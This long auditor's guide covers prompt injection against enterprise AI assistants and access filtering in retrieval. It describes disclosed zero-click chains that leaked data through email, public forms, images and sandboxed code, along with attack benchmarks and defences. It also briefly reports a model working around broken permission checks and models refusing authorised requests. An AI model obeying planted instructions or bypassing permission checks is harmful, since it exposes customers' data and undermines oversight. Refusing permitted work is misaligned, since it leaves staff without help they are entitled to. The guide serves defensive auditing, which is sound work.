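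Ravia and Willison disagree somewhat about how new it was. Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for an untrusted email that makes the model draw on trusted data, arguing that a precise name helps people build a precise defence, as it did for some kinds of memory error. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title as Ravia's, saw no need for a new term because models have never been able to take account of where their text came from. He seems right about the cause, but Ravia's term is still useful to auditors because they can check for an outsider's email and an internal file in the same context.

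The same team, now part of the security company Cato Networks, has since found more. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three further zero-click chains in Copilot on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three began with an email nobody had opened and that Microsoft's injection defences stopped none of them. The data left by a different exit each time:

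| Exit | Control that failed | Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox | The sandbox's network restrictions | 17 September 2026 |
| A document that Copilot created | Background processing of the file followed a link inside it | 11 November 2026 |
| An image in the answer | Microsoft's Bing service fetched the image's address | 15 November 2026 |

Cato knows of no affected customers. Copilot could now create files and run code, and each ability gave attackers another way to get data out. Attackers can still send it instructions by email, much as they could in EchoLeak, because an assistant that helps with email has to read it.

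### Public forms

An attacker who uses email needs an address, but anyone can submit text through a public form, and the firm wants its agent to act on those submissions.

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two flaws of this kind. The first, ShareLeak, affected agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), text entered in a SharePoint form could trigger the agent's connected actions and email customer data to an outsider. The second, PipeLeak, affected Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform. An agent reading a form for new sales enquiries treated a stranger's text as trusted instructions and could return data about other enquiries by email. The agents already had permission to read the data and send email, but the flaws let anyone who submitted a form control how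 they used those permissions.

Claw Times, relying on a VentureBeat article, reports that Capsule told Microsoft about ShareLeak on 24 November 2025 and that Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, but that the patch did not fully prevent leaks. The official record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), does not mention a failed patch, but it was last updated on 1 April, so the omission is weak evidence that the patch worked. Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for actions that send email.

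Auditors should also be careful with incident databases. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce*, an AI-generated entry, states that attackers exploited the flaws in practice. But CISA recorded exploitation of the Microsoft flaw as "none" in January, and none of these accounts names a victim. The entry most likely misreports the researchers' demonstration as an attack.

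In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the security company Zenity had extracted company names and deal sizes from Agentforce by planting instructions through a Salesforce enquiry form. The attack required no login or click. Zenity bypassed Trusted URLs, a limit on outgoing links that Salesforce had added after an earlier flaw called ForcedLeak (Willison, 2025). Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished repairing the limit on 18 August. Poireault does not report any use of the flaw by real attackers.

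The repair blocked the way data got out, but text from the form still reaches the agent. That may be a reasonable choice for Salesforce, whose customers want enquiries handled automatically. A customer's auditor should still record the form as an open route to the agent, and ask how much of the database the agent needs to answer one enquiry. Zenity pointed out that it could have used its text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach.

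### Marking and screening outside text

The easiest defence is to label outside text in the context and tell the model not to obey it, as Reddy and Gujral recommend for email from external senders. This causes almost no loss of usefulness, because the model can still summarise what it reads. However, Ye and colleagues found that models treat text partly according to its style and can overlook the label, so labelling gives very little assurance on its own. The auditor can at least verify that ordinary code adds the label based on the message's real origin, and that a sender cannot imitate the label's closing mark to make the rest of an email look trusted.

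A classifier can remove a planted instruction before the model sees it, but only if it recognises the instruction, so repairs that rely on one deserve suspicion. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers describe an earlier zero-click leak in a Copilot Studio agent, which Microsoft fixed within two months. Their original text no longer worked, but their tests led them to think the fix was mainly a classifier that blocked that text, and they doubted that it made other agents safe. An auditor who retests a repair with only the original wording could therefore pass one that other wordings might still get past.

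Stricter screening also blocks legitimate mail. Suppose the firm receives 5,000 outside emails a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them. The assistant would then ignore 25 legitimate messages a day, including some complaints that the account manager asked it to find. If one malicious email arrives each day and the classifier catches it 95% of the time, about 96% of the flagged messages are harmless, and reviewers will soon expect every warning to be false. Tests of attack success rates, which a later section covers, don't measure these errors unless they also include legitimate mail.

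### Separating sources

Separating outside content from internal content gives a stronger guarantee. If the retrieval code never returns outside email for a question about internal projects, a planted email cannot affect the answer, however persuasive it is. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into tiers of trust and drawing each answer from one tier, using internal sources by default and outside ones only when the user asks for them. They argue that this design would have stopped EchoLeak. They neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments, but their reasoning holds as long as each source is in the right tier.

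Separating the tiers is a drawback for questions that need both. To tell the account manager what a customer has complained about and whether the firm has already replied, the assistant needs the customer's emails and the firm's own records. If these were kept apart, she would have to ask twice and compare the answers herself. The drawback is much smaller for project questions, so the firm could reasonably use separation for those and something else for complaints.

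### Confirmation by a person

Salesforce's answer to PipeLeak was to have a person confirm emails before the agent sends them. TechTarget, summarising a Dark Reading article, notes the criticism that this undermines the autonomy people buy agents for. A firm that receives hundreds of enquiries a day might well agree. One reply is that an agent can still read, sort and draft without supervision, so the person only has to check what leaves the firm. However, most testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, and confirmation gives little protection if staff approve emails by habit.

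Confirmation can work if the screen shows the actual recipient, the full message and any attachment, and if ordinary code fills in those details, since a summary written by the model could hide what the person needs to see. The auditor should also read the list of actions exempt from confirmation, because an exemption that seems harmless can be unsafe. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, May 2026) describes an agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could contain external images, which leaked data when the user opened the message.

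### The Rule of Two

Meta's rule allows an agent at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive access, and the power to change things or communicate outward. The rule applies to a session rather than a product, so the auditor can check each row of the inventory separately. In the firm's assistant, the email, contact-form and ticket tasks have all three properties. Answering questions about projects involves only two if the harness excludes documents that outsiders can edit.

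The rule is meant to protect against data theft, not to ensure that the answers are correct. Willison's objection also applies here, since an agent with no private data could still fill the customer database with false enquiries.

The rule restricts the most useful tasks, which tend to need all three properties. Splitting such a task between two sessions works only if what passes between them is too narrow to contain an instruction, such as a customer number and one complaint type from a fixed list. For example, one session might read a customer's email and write a summary, and a second session, with no access to the mailbox, might send the reply. If the summary repeats a sentence from the email, the second session is also reading untrusted input.

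### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL is a design that builds this kind of narrow passage into the harness. Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads strangers' text. For the account manager's request, it would work like this:

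1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program: find this customer's messages, extract the complaints, look up the customer's address, and draft a reply to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. When a step requires reading an email, a second model with no tools reads it and returns a value in the form that the program specified, such as a list of complaints.
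4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the firm's rules.

An instruction in the customer's email reaches only the second model, which cannot call tools. In Shavit's audit, by contrast, the agent that chooses the tool calls has read the outside text, and the audit has to catch its bad choices.

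A fixed plan is not enough without the records in step 4. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in the customer's latest email. Sending the contract is part of the plan, but the address comes from text that an outsider wrote, and an attacker could supply a different one. The interpreter can use the records to trace the address to the email, then block the message or ask the manager to confirm.

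If the interpreter has no errors and the firm's rules are right, planted text cannot cause a tool call that the rules forbid. The text can still make the list of complaints false, because the second model reads whatever the customer wrote. Somebody also has to write and maintain the rules. If the rules are so strict that the interpreter keeps asking for confirmation, staff will start approving requests without reading them.

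CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit also used, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. Losing about one in twelve of the tasks that would otherwise have succeeded is a modest loss for protecting a mailbox and a customer database. Real work may suffer more, because benchmark requests are short and clear about what the user wants. An agent cannot plan some tasks until it has read the content involved. If a user asks it to "deal with whatever is in this ticket", the right actions depend on what the ticket says, and an agent that could carry them out freely would be open to attack by anyone who can write a ticket.

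One option is for the assistant to read an open-ended ticket, propose a plan and wait for a person to approve it, while routine work runs unattended. Following up a website enquiry is routine because it takes the same steps every time, but the reply goes to an address that a stranger typed into the form, so the firm's rule has to restrict what the reply may contain. The harness would supply the number of the new enquiry, and the interpreter would allow the reply to include that enquiry's details and the firm's public price list, but nothing from any other customer's record.

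## Measuring resistance to injected instructions

Whatever defences the firm uses, it will want to know how often the model follows injected instructions. Model developers and makers of defences publish figures for this. An auditor needs to know how the testers obtained a figure before relying on it.

### What an injection test measures

Each test case combines a user's task, a planted instruction and a check of whether the agent followed that instruction. For the firm's assistant, the task might be to summarise a customer's complaints. One of the test emails would contain an instruction to send the customer's record to an outside address. After the run, a program would search the test mail server for an outgoing message with the record.

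Testers then report rates over many cases. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, use three:

- Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the planted instruction.
- Clean utility is the share of runs without planted text in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Utility under attack is the same share when the planted text is present.

The utility figures are necessary because an agent would have an attack success rate of zero if it refused to open any email or was too weak to carry out the planted instruction.

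Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *AutoPI* (2026) describes the scoring in IPI Arena, a newer benchmark in which each scenario has up to four criteria. A program checks the tool call, and a language model mostly judges whether the agent hid the injection and the harmful action from the user. If an attack must meet every criterion to count, an agent that sends out a customer's record and then tells the user about it passes, although the firm using the agent would probably consider that a failure.

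### AgentDojo and its successors

AgentDojo has been the common test bed since 2024. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with 40 in an office, 21 in the chat program Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. Combining these tasks with planted instructions gives 629 scenarios, and a program scores each one by checking the state of the simulated system.

In the logs that Shavit replayed, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024 carried out the planted instruction in 300 of the 629 scenarios. Newer models rarely comply with the same attack text. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, did so in 0.3% of cases without any defence, and Shavit's live pilot with GPT-5.2 had no successful attacks. AgentDojo's original attack is therefore no longer useful for comparing defences on models like these, because its success rate will be close to zero whether the defence is good or useless.

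Several successors appeared in 2026. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, and DTap offers more than fifty simulated environments modelled on products such as Google Workspace and PayPal. AutoDojo keeps the tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn but generates new planted text for each agent and defence it tests.

AutoDojo also sorts AgentDojo's tasks by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as an address change that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave a detail to a document, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The most open ones ask the agent to do whatever a to-do list says. With no defence and the original attack, GPT-4o-mini followed the planted instruction in 87.5% of the most open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. A benchmark average therefore depends on its mix of tasks, and a firm whose staff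 often tell the assistant to "deal with this ticket" should expect a higher rate than the average.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses planted text written in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the results of earlier attempts and revises the text accordingly. Real attackers can often do this. For example, someone who tries to make an agent send them an email will know whether it arrives.

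AutoDojo automates the adaptive test. A language model proposes new planted text for up to six rounds per target, knowing how often earlier versions worked but not which defence is present. These are some of the results for GPT-4o-mini, an older model:

| Defence | How it works | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens what the agent reads | 0.0% | 28.0% |
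| ProtectAI | A classifier screens what the agent reads | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model removes suspected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | A plan limits tool calls, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard looks perfect in the fixed test, but it reduced clean utility by a quarter to a half on every model because it removed harmless content that the agent needed. The team includes developers of PIGuard, which did badly, and of ROPE, a defence that did well.

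Defences that limit the agent's actions resisted attacks better than those that screen text. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attack success stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, though it reduced clean utility the most on four of the five models. Results also depended on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive test raised attack success against DRIFT from 0.3% to only 1.5%.

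An adaptive test can underestimate how often injected instructions succeed. AutoDojo requires its text to differ from the examples it starts with, and against some weak defences its text did worse than the original attack. An auditor should run both the adaptive and the original attack and report the higher success rate.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with a much larger attack effort than six rounds. The team came mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. For two defences that work by changing the prompt, the success rate rose from as low as 1% in a fixed test to over 95% under the team's attacks. The team also held a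 contest with more than 500 participants. They succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

These rates apply to a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. They also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. A firm worried about ordinary criminals might find AutoDojo's attacker more realistic, but the higher rates are the safer guide if it holds data that someone would spend months trying to get.

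A developer's own adaptive test may also overstate how well a defence works. An earlier study of image classifiers broke thirteen defences that their developers had already tested adaptively.

### What model developers report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all use the benchmark behind IPI Arena in their reports. Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, according to TechFeed. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, tool use and control of a graphical interface, and its 1,130 attacks were chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had become too good for the scores to be informative.

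Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark. For comparison, TechFeed reports that Opus 5, from July, had an attack success rate of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, while the rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios.

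A model's score can vary widely with its task. VentureBeat cites these figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with added safeguards. The coding figure therefore does not apply if the firm's assistant works through the graphical interface of a web-based customer system.

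Equal-terms comparisons of different companies' models are harder to find. In May 2026, Wizwand's leaderboard *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* listed attack success rates of 10.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since, so the order may have changed.

Attack success rates are easy to misread when a test makes many attempts per scenario. Digital Applied (2026) cites a rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 under adaptive attack in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, the model is highly resistant. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeed, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. An auditor should check which rate a system card gives before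 citing it.

### The statistics of repeated attempts

Suppose the auditor makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value at which a clean run of n attempts would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is 2.95% for 100 attempts, 14% for the 20 attempts in Shavit's pilot, and 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios.

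An attacker needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success per attempt. At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 0.2%, one malicious email a day for a year gives about 52%. A clean run of 100 tests can't rule out a rate as high as the upper bound of 2.95% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

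Both formulas assume that attempts are independent with the same chance of success, and the developers' own figures show that this often fails. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark in 2025. The table compares those rates, and the later ones above, with what independence would predict:

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Independence predicts | Measured |
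|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is lower every time, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of a firm's tasks are immune and each attempt on the other half succeeds 2% of the time. The average is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeed at least once with probability ½ × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 43%, instead of the 63% expected if every task had a 1% rate. But an attacker who can find out which tasks are vulnerable has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts on one of them.

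The formula underestimates the danger, however, when an attacker improves the text after each failure, because the fiftieth attempt is then more likely to succeed than the first. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of a widely sold product and send the target only the version that works.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. If the auditor's 100 attempts are ten tries at each of ten scenarios, and the agent either always resists or always fails in a given scenario, the auditor has made only ten observations. This raises the upper bound from 3% to 26%. The outside test of Claude Code's default check had 720 failed attempts over 72 scenarios. The bound is 0.4% if every attempt is treated as independent and 4% if only scenarios are counted. Shavit allowed for this dependence by calculating his intervals from repeated random samples of whole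 tasks instead of individual runs.

### Why low scores and new flaws coexist

People disagree about whether the recent scores mark a turning point. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (reposted by Willison, 2026), and The Decoder suggested in a headline that prompt injection in browsers may be solved. But OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and researchers are still finding flaws in products. For example, Cato disclosed its three Copilot chains on 3 December 2026.

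A model can have a low attack success rate on a benchmark even as researchers disclose successful attacks against it, because the benchmark estimates how often attacks work and a disclosure shows only that one does. Researchers can try thousands of variations on a single product and publish the one that succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have an 86% chance of producing at least one success. Disclosures don't normally include the number of failed attempts, so a run of them can't establish that models are getting worse.

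A product may also run an older or cheaper model than the one with the best score. Some flaws, such as the forged clicks in Claude for Chrome, do not depend on the model's resistance.

Benchmarks can also miss conditions that occur in real use. A run in AgentDojo is three to five tool calls long, while a deployed agent may make hundreds. When a long session approaches the model's context limit, the harness replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei et al., 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Every time, the harness inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

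This undermines defences such as Progent when they derive their rules from the user's latest message, because the summary can carry an outsider's text into that message. When a small model wrote the summary, injections that Progent had blocked before compaction succeeded afterwards about as often as with no defence. Stronger models flagged planted instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had already named a payee, and a notice from the attacker gave a different account. Rules derived from a strong model's summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, while rules derived from the user's own words never did.

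Fei and colleagues fixed this by giving the rule-writing step only the user's authenticated messages, while the agent still reads the summary. No attack succeeded in 40 repeated AgentDojo runs, which puts an upper bound of about 7% on the attack success rate if the runs were independent. The design is stronger evidence than these runs, because the outsider's text no longer reaches the step that writes the rules.

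Models have improved enough that a firm moving from a 2024 model to a current one probably removes most of its exposure to crude injection attempts. The upgrade may not protect it from an attacker who picks the weakest task and keeps trying, and no published score measures how well the firm's own assistant would resist.

### Using a score in one audit

A low score in a system card shows only that the tested version of the model rarely obeyed the planted texts used, in the settings tested and within the number of attempts made. The auditor can use it to judge how likely an attack is to succeed, and perhaps to choose between models. The version matters because Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, about ten weeks after the earlier model's system card.

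For the firm's assistant, the auditor would run a separate test on the copy, using requests that staff actually make. The test should include open-ended requests, every route by which outsiders' text gets in, and a few sessions long enough to trigger compaction. Suppose the auditor tries ten wordings in each of 30 scenarios and none of the 300 attempts succeeds. The upper bound on the attack success rate is 1% if all the attempts are independent and 9.5% if only the scenarios are. The auditor should report both figures, how many ordinary tasks the assistant completed with its defences on, and whether the wordings were fixed or adapted during the test.

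Injection tests don't measure harm that agents cause without injected instructions. In the fault tests by Ma and colleagues, agents dropped a required protection after a tool failed, without any instruction to do so. The system card that describes Mythos 5.1 as robust also reports that the model sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a user's task. Anthropic found this and similar behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

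Since no feasible number of attempts can bring the upper bound on the injection success rate to zero, the auditor should also test what happens when the model obeys an injected instruction. On the test copy, a short script can replace the model and output the forbidden tool call, for example an email to an unapproved address containing a fake customer's record. If the mail server rejects the email, that theft fails. If the email goes out, the firm is relying on the model's resistance alone, and the auditor should report this reliance even if every injection attempt failed.

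## Where access filters sit

The script that replaces the model can also test what the assistant can read. Suppose the script searches the shared drive for salary figures on behalf of the junior customer support employee. If the search returns the payroll spreadsheet, only the model's judgment would keep her from seeing its contents. An access filter, a check that limits which records a person's request can reach, should have removed the spreadsheet before the search returned its results.

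Search software doesn't do this by default. Most retrieval systems split documents into passages and convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The search compares the question's embedding with the stored ones, ranks the passages by similarity and returns the top few. A payroll spreadsheet is an excellent match for a question about salaries, whoever asks it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a safe search as

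{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

D is the set of stored documents, q is the question, θ is the minimum relevance, and P is the policy that determines whether user u may access document d. An ordinary search applies only the relevance threshold and does not check P.

Arceo and Narsing tested retrieval with and without an access filter. They invented three departments with 100 documents each and had users from one department ask for another's material, 300 times per configuration. Without a filter, between 98% and 100% of these probes returned at least one forbidden passage; with one, none did. Every probe asked for something in another department's files, which almost guaranteed a high rate, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary questions leak. It does show that relevance ranking alone offers no protection. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a request,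 while the model took several seconds to answer.

The filter worked equally well in the user's own program and on the server, but a user who controls the program can skip the filter. The firm should therefore run the filter on the server.

### Four places for a check

A permission check can stand at four points on the way from the shared drive to the employee's screen:

| Place | What the check does | Before ranking? | Before the model reads? |
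|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion, when a job copies documents into the store | Leaves the payroll spreadsheet out | Yes | Yes |
| Inside the search | Considers only passages she may read | In most designs | Yes |
| Between the search and the model | Removes forbidden passages from the results | No | Yes |
| After the answer | Removes forbidden text from the answer | No | No |

Leaving payroll data out of the store is very safe, but then the HR manager can't ask about it either. Most firms would instead have the ingestion job label each passage with who may read it, so that a later check can use the label.

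People who argue about filtering "before or after retrieval" often treat the table's last two columns as one question. If the access check comes after ranking, forbidden passages can crowd out permitted ones and make the results worse. Confidentiality depends on whether the check comes before the model reads the passages. A filter between the search and the model can therefore keep payroll data secret but still give the employee poor results.

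Some systems use another model, called a reranker, to read the candidate passages and sort them by relevance. If an outside company hosts the reranker and the access filter runs after it, the firm sends that company any payroll data in the passages before the filter can remove it. The auditor should therefore check what data reaches the reranker, as with any other model that reads the passages.

A check on the finished answer happens too late to keep data from the model, which may already have put a salary into a search term or a saved note. It is also unreliable, since a filter that looks for salary amounts would miss "your colleague earns rather more than you do". In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) point out that tools of this kind can't detect whether a response draws on documents the user isn't allowed to open. Such a tool might still be useful as an alarm.

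### Filtering inside the search

A metadata filter limits a search to passages whose stored labels match the employee's groups. The harness takes those groups from her login session and adds them to the search as a condition. As with a shared service account, the protection fails if a programmer forgets the condition.

Row-level security moves the condition into the database. An administrator attaches a rule to a table, and the database applies it to every query, even if the query's author forgot about permissions. The auditor needs to check which account the harness uses, since some accounts are exempt. In PostgreSQL, for example, a table's owner bypasses these rules by default.

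Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared a filter in the application's code with one in PostgreSQL. In a simulation of 1,000 queries that modelled bugs in application filters, the application leaked another tenant's data in two queries (0.2%) and the database in none. The 0.2% depends on how the simulation modelled the bugs, so it doesn't show how often real systems leak. The database's result is also weak evidence, because a system that leaks in 0.2% of queries would get through 1,000 queries without a leak about 14% of the time.

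The better argument for filtering in the database is that it applies the condition before it returns any row. However, the tenant condition in the paper's example is written into the query itself, so a programmer could still leave it out. Attaching the condition to the table as a rule removes that risk.

Filtering inside the search can also make the results incomplete. Large stores use an approximate index, often a network of links between similar passages, which the search follows instead of comparing the question with every passage. If the search skips forbidden passages, it may lose the links that lead to permitted ones. Some databases therefore follow the links first and then discard forbidden passages inside the database. This is just as confidential but may return too few results. Budigi and Sirigiri measured speed and leaks, but not how many of the right documents their query found.

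Separate stores avoid the problem by giving each group its own index. A search can't return a document that its index doesn't hold, so this works well for tenants that share nothing. Within one firm, though, people belong to overlapping groups, and ten roles can combine in up to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) treats an index for every combination as a baseline, because the indexes would use too much memory and switching between them would slow every query.

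### Filtering after the search

A post-filter runs after the search has ranked all documents and before the model sees the results. It removes any document the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes two ways to do this. The harness can check the user's permission for each result in turn, or fetch the full list of documents the user may read and keep only the results on it.

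The main advantage of a live check is that it uses current permissions. If HR removes an employee from a project at 10:00, a live check can refuse her the project's files at 10:01, while the labels in the store may stay wrong until the next copying job. The store's rules are also simpler. An employee may be allowed to read a file because she belongs to a team that owns the folder it sits in. With a live check, the permission system works this out, and the store only has to record which document each passage came from.

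The case against post-filtering is mostly arithmetic. Suppose the search returns ten results and the employee may read 2% of the documents. If entitlement and relevance are independent, the chance that none of the ten survives is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The assistant would then tell her it had found nothing, even if the store held a document that answered her question. The search would have to return 149 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one permitted result, and about 250 on average to yield five.

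In practice, a user's permission to see a document is rarely independent of its relevance to their query. Support staff mostly ask about support, so more of their results should pass the filter than this calculation predicts. Fewer will pass than predicted when someone asks about pay.

#### Two tests that seem to disagree

Arceo and Narsing measured how a post-filter's recall, the share of the right passages that reach the final five, changes as a store grows. Their filter drew on five times as many candidates as it needed and let no forbidden passage through. But recall fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. Above 100 passages, it was inversely proportional to the size of the store. That suggests the test ranked the user's own documents barely higher than others, so recall would probably fall less in a real store.

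*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, September 2026) found that a post-filter caused no loss of recall. Liu generated 10,000 artificial histories in which an agent talks with several people, and tested whether it could later recall the facts that its current listeners were entitled to hear. The post-filter ranked every item, took the top 20, removed the forbidden ones and passed on up to five of the rest.

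| Method | Entitled facts found in the top five | Forbidden items passed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.4% | In 82% of contexts |
| Separate store for each conversation | 74.0% | None |
| Post-filter on the top 20 | 97.2% | None |
| Filter before ranking | 97.2% | None |

Filtering after ranking matched filtering before ranking in all 10,000 histories. Unfiltered search did badly even at finding permitted facts, because facts about other people took up places in the results. In private conversations, separate stores failed to retrieve facts that the person had heard in a group and was entitled to hear again.

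The post-filter worked well because each question had at most eight similar facts about other people, too few to fill the 20 candidate places. For the employee who may read 2% of the store, the filter would remove all 20 candidates 67% of the time, again assuming independence. The two tests are therefore compatible. A post-filter works when the candidate list is long enough to include permitted documents that rank below the forbidden ones. An auditor can check this by logging how many candidates remain after filtering for users with narrow access.

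#### The 86.1% figure

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems, reports that post-filtering, which means retrieving first and filtering afterwards, exposes unauthorised context in 86.1% of queries. The figure comes from a 2026 study by Rohith Namboothiri, and the survey does not define exposure when citing the figure.

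The figure probably counts searches whose unfiltered results contained something forbidden. The model writing the answer is unlikely to have read forbidden text that often, because a working post-filter removes that text first, as it did in both tests above. In a related paper, Namboothiri argues that a system should check authorisation before it decides which documents are candidates, and by that standard any forbidden candidate is a failure.

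If that reading is right, the number is unsurprising. A user who may read 82% of a store has an 86% chance of getting at least one forbidden document among ten random results. The exposure is real if a reranker or an outside service handles the candidates, but an auditor shouldn't quote the number as the rate at which post-filtered assistants leak.

#### Using both

The firm could combine the two methods. Corkrean (2026), in a talk at the OSS Finance Forum, recommended first shrinking the candidate set with coarse filters that take little compute, then checking the results against live permissions. Suppose the support department's files make up 10% of the store and include everything the employee may read. If the search covers only those files, the share she may read rises from 2% to 20%, and the chance that she may read none of ten results falls from 82% to 11%. The live check then removes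 whatever she may not read, and the harness keeps fetching until it has enough passages or the remaining matches are too weak.

Out-of-date labels do less harm in this arrangement. If the employee has lost access to a file, the live check blocks it. If she has gained access, at worst the assistant misses the file until the labels are updated.

Wherever the filter sits, it protects only the requests that pass through it. An assistant may also open a document by its number, follow links from one document to related ones, count matching documents or reuse a stored answer. The auditor should try the forbidden request by each route. The reply also shouldn't reveal how many results the filter removed, because someone asking about planned redundancies could infer from "three documents withheld" that some are planned.

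### Filters that depend on a model

Some systems ask a model to decide whether a person's role entitles them to an answer. This is appealing when the documents are unlabelled, but the measured results are poor. One such filter, ARBITER, scored an F1 of 0.89 over 389 queries, while a simple static filter scored 0.93 to 0.94, according to the survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues. The survey also cites a confidentiality filter whose recall dropped to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

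Telling a model who has authorised what helps it refuse unauthorised requests, but doesn't help it complete authorised ones. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark, pairs each authorised request with an unauthorised one. When models received authorisation information, the share of unauthorised requests they refused rose from 40% to 86%, but they completed only 61% to 63% of authorised requests in every condition. Some refused just because the data belonged to HR, whatever the permissions were. Real policies may be harder still, since *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) found that longer and more complex policies made every system tested less reliable.

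A model is more useful for finding documents whose labels look wrong, such as a salary list open to all staff. If a person reviews its suggestions, a false alarm wastes only a little of that person's time.

### Wrong permissions and old copies

A correctly placed filter can still enforce the wrong rule. In its October 2025 article warning about write access to stores, NVIDIA's red team also described three common reasons why users can read documents they shouldn't. The source may have the wrong permissions, the ingestion job may use a token with too much access, or changes at the source may reach the store late.

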